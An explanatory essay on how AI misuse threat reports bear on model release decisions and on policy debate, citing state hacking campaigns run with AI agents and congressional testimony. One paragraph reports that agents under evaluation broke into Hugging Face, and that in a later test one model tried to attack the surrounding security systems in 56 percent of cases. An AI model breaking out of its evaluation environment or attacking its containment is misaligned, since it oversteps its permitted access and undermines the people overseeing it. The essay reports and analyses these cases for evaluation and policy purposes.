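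If a company relies on catching hackers after they get past the model's refusals, its record of catching them is evidence about whether the model is safe to release, so threat reports can inform that decision. The important figures are how long an operation ran before the company noticed it and how much damage it had done by then. GTG-2002, for example, had extorted victims for at least a month. Developers' reports seldom give such figures, although these would be easier to produce than an estimate of uplift.

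OpenAI made some of its largest changes in 2026 after an accident in which agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It also used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build a new test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI could build this test within weeks because it had full records of the incident and controlled the systems that had caused it, whereas developers rarely know as much about a criminal's operation.

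### In Congress and in policy debates

Misuse has probably mattered more to politicians. Within days of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation, over Yann LeCun's objections. In December 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security at a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services.

The testimony gave the report more authority but little new support, because Graham represented the company that had written it. Speaking under oath gives a witness a strong reason not to lie, but it doesn't make a rough estimate more exact or give members of Congress access to the logs.

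Legislators often have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to deserve attention, and a real case can help them. GTG-1002, a campaign against about 30 organisations, is easier to explain to voters than a score on Cybench. It was good evidence that state hackers were already using AI agents, but much weaker evidence for any particular law. The argument for requiring developers to test models before release, for example, depends on what the next model could do, which the campaign could not show. The campaign is more relevant to a rule requiring developers to report misuse, because the public learned of it only when Anthropic chose to publish.

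By the spring of 2026, the policy debate had started to draw directly on what models could do. The Council on Foreign Relations also used the words "inflection point", this time about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its capabilities. Anthropic's claim six months earlier had relied on two criminal cases as well as test scores, but the Council's argument did not depend on criminal cases.

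By autumn, CISA and its British and Canadian counterparts could base their warnings on attacks they had seen themselves. Much of their advice would be sensible whether Claude had done 90 percent of GTG-1002's work or half of it.
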